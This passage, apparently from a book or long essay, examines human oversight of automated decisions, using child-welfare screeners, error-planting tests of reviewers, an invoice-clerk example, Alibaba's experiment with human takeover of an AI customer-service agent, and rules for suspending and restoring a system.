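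The recalculated score is what the program would have displayed if it had worked, not the truth about a family. The comparison therefore shows that screeners did better than a broken program, but doesn't show that they would improve on a working one. Some evidence suggests that they had picked out families who needed help. When screeners investigated calls with scores of 11 to 15 that were too low, the county later offered services in more than half of them, compared with 15 per cent of the others. But nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the calls they closed, just as nobody knows what defendants kept in jail would have done if judges had released them.

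De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well partly because they had the caller's account and could look up the missing history in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. Screeners who join later may not be as good at it. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators in automated plants.

The screeners seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the fault behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have found it if the program had shown the figures it used. The county could also have examined the overrides. If screeners keep investigating families with low scores and the investigations keep finding serious problems, someone should check what the program is missing.

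Green mentions the Allegheny study but contrasts it with an experiment in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. One county's experience can't outweigh the many studies he cites, but it does suggest that an override needs experienced staff with time and their own access to the facts to work.

### Planting errors

An organisation can test whether its operators would notice a fault by planting errors. It takes past cases with known answers, changes some of the system's outputs to wrong ones, and mixes the cases into the day's work. It then measures the share of wrong outputs that operators catch and the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. It needs both figures because an operator who rejected every output would catch all the wrong ones.

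Beck and colleagues measured both in their experiment with company emissions figures. Each person's results came from seven figures, four of them wrong. How many errors people caught depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented figure | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the accounting rules | 31% |

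A company testing its reviewers needs to plant the kinds of error its system makes, in roughly the same proportions. If a company whose system mostly breaks accounting rules planted only typing errors, it would conclude that its reviewers caught four in five errors, when they would actually catch fewer than one in three. The test should also include correct outputs that look wrong. In one table, people needed specialist knowledge to see that the AI's figure was right, and only 21 per cent judged it correctly.

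Counting wrongly rejected figures as well as missed errors can change the verdict on a rule. People who had to supply the right number whenever they rejected one missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for people without that requirement, and a fuller statistical analysis found no clear difference. The extra work seems to have discouraged both useful and needless changes, so asking shop managers to explain large changes may do less harm than the missed errors alone would suggest.

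Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, but this made no measurable difference to how people treated the next seven. If the same is true at work, planting a few obvious errors at the start of a shift won't keep staff alert.

Staff should know that the organisation plants errors, but not when. The organisation also has to stop every planted error before it affects anyone, for example by holding back the payment. It should review cases where the operator agreed with the system as well as those she changed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping, and asking people for their own judgement before they see the system's. Green also cites experiments in which people did better when they had to decide first.

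### A log of 1,000 decisions

Suppose a company uses a program to read suppliers' invoices and fill in the amount to pay, and a clerk can change any amount before the payment goes out. The company tests the clerk with 1,000 old invoices, planting errors in 100 and making sure the other 900 are right.

| | Program wrong | Program right |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk changes the amount | 70 | 36 |
| Clerk approves it | 30 | 864 |

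She catches 70 per cent of the errors and wrongly changes 4 per cent of the correct amounts. (For simplicity, whenever she changes a wrong amount, she gets it right.) There were 100 errors before she started and 66 afterwards, so she seems to be a useful check.

Overrides help only if p × c (the errors she corrects) exceeds (1 − p) × w (the errors she introduces). In the test, p × c was 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07 and (1 − p) × w was 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.036, so her overrides helped. But the company chose the 10 per cent error rate to avoid testing her on many thousands of invoices, and the program's error rate in ordinary work is 3 per cent. At that rate, she would correct 21 errors in 1,000 invoices and introduce about 39, raising the total from 30 to about 48.

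Chance is unlikely to explain her failure. With 100 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 60 to 78 per cent, and with 900 correct amounts, her rate of wrong changes could be between about 2.9 and 5.5 per cent. At a 3 per cent error rate, she would have to be more than 32 times as likely to change a wrong amount as a right one. Even the best ends of both ranges give a ratio of only 27. If anything, the test overstates her performance, because people may watch less closely when errors are rare.

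The company could let the program pay every invoice, which would leave 30 errors. It might do better to have a colleague check each change the clerk proposes. She proposes only about 60 per 1,000 invoices, so the colleague wouldn't have much to read. If the colleague stops three-quarters of the wrong changes and mistakenly blocks a tenth of the right ones, the clerk's catch rate falls to 63 per cent and her rate of wrong changes to 1 per cent. About 21 errors then remain, fewer than with the program alone or with the clerk's unchecked veto.

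This works only if the colleague is good at telling the clerk's right changes from her wrong ones, so the company should test the colleague too. If a missed error costs more than about 1.8 times as much as a wrong change, for example because it means paying a fraudster, even the original veto is better than none.

Planting errors is a much faster way to learn this than checking a sample of the clerk's approvals. In 1,000 real invoices she approves about 940 amounts, of which nine are wrong, so a sample of 100 approvals would contain about one error. The sample may, however, turn up kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

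### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with many steps, such as settling a customer's complaint. Like the welfare clerk, a user who has to approve every step can run out of time to read them, and approving without reading becomes more tempting as the agent makes fewer mistakes.

Qi and Wang model the consequences mathematically. A worker divides her limited time among projects that she does with an AI system. As the AI improves, she can safely spend less effort on each project and complete more of them. But if she overestimates it, she cuts her effort too far, and over some range a more capable system produces worse results. For example, suppose an agent gets 5 per cent of actions wrong and its user catches 80 per cent of the errors, leaving 1 per cent of actions with uncaught errors. If a new version gets only 2 per cent wrong but the user catches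 just 10 per cent of the errors, that figure rises to 1.8 per cent.

The model describes what can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. Paying people to stay alert isn't an easy solution either. Qi and Wang cite theoretical work by Bastani and Cachon in which vigilance becomes harder to reward as AI becomes more reliable. If a company pays £10 for each error caught and one action in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who catches every error earns an average of 10p per action. If one in 1,000 is wrong, she earns 1p per action for the same reading.

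*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Freelance workers there answer customers' questions by text. Alibaba gave an AI agent the standard problems, about 6 per cent of chats, and left the rest to people. A worker watched over each of the agent's chats and could take over at any time, but didn't have to approve each step. Because workers couldn't watch everything, an algorithm also monitored the chats and called the worker in when the agent got stuck or the customer became annoyed.

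Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to this arrangement, while 345 others kept answering every chat themselves. Chats suitable for the agent became 16.8 per cent shorter, and customers were no more likely to return within a week with the same problem. But customers rated these chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale.

The sorting was far from perfect. A person took over 65 per cent of the 11,069 chats the agent began, most often because the customer needed something the agent couldn't do. Wang and colleagues compared the agent's chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

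| Who took over, and why | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm called the worker: agent was stuck | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm called the worker: customer was upset | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3 points (uncertain) | −0.52 |
| Nobody | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

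Workers rescued the chats in which the agent got stuck, although these took longer. They did much worse with upset customers, whose chats had usually gone on for a while before the algorithm brought them in. In these chats, the workers replied more slowly, wrote less and offered fewer solutions than in others they took over. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little hope of putting things right. Pay doesn't explain the difference, since workers earned the same for every chat in this group.

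Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention matters most, which is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because Alibaba assigned workers at random without randomising when they took over. A chat was put in the "upset" group because the customer was upset, whereas the similar chats used for comparison included many calm customers, so some of the low ratings would have occurred however early the worker stepped in. Alibaba could test timing by calling workers in earlier for a random half of the chats in which the first signs of annoyance appear.

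In the last row, when nobody stepped in, the agent seems to have solved problems about as well as people do, in about a third of the time, but customers still disliked it. A company that counted only solved problems would have missed this and judged full automation a success.

In the chats that workers handled alone, ratings rose by 0.09 points and workers switched away from the customer less often. These chats made up 94 per cent of the total, so a small gain in them could roughly offset the larger loss in the agent's chats, and overall ratings didn't measurably change. Alibaba could instead have had specialists supervise the agent. They might have stepped in sooner, but they would have spent their days with customers the agent had already failed to help, and might have lost touch with ordinary problems. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

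### Withdrawing authority and giving it back

Sometimes an organisation should respond to a fault by taking the whole task away from the system instead of correcting errors case by case. This decision is easier if the organisation has set the conditions for it beforehand, because after a serious failure some managers will want to switch the system off for good and others will call the failure a freak event.

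Suppose a company accepts an error rate of 1 per cent and has experts check 200 of the system's decisions each week. It should expect them to find about two errors. If it suspends the system whenever they find seven or more, it will suspend a system whose error rate is still 1 per cent about once in four and a half years. If the error rate rises to 5 per cent, the company has an 88 per cent chance of suspending the system within the first week. Suspending it at three errors would catch the change sooner, but the company would then also suspend a system whose error rate was still 1 per cent about one week in three.

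A weekly count suits errors that are common and fairly minor. For a rare, disastrous error, such as a system that keeps pushing an airliner's nose down, one confirmed case should be enough.

Restoring the system's authority takes more evidence than withdrawing it. Fixing the known fault isn't enough, because the repair may have introduced another one. The company can run the system without acting on its output while people make the decisions, then compare the two. If the system makes no errors in 300 decisions, its true error rate is probably below 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 decisions without an error. The system can then return in stages, first suggesting decisions, then acting unless someone stops it, and finally acting alone on the kinds of case where it has passed.

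An override depends on having people who can do the work while the agent is off. Alibaba's workers were still answering 94 per cent of chats, so taking over the agent's share would have added only about 6 per cent to their workload. If an agent handled 600 of every 1,000 chats and the company kept only enough staff for the other 400, switching it off would give each worker two and a half times as much work. The company would still have the right to switch off a faulty agent, but would probably leave it running because it had too few people to replace it.
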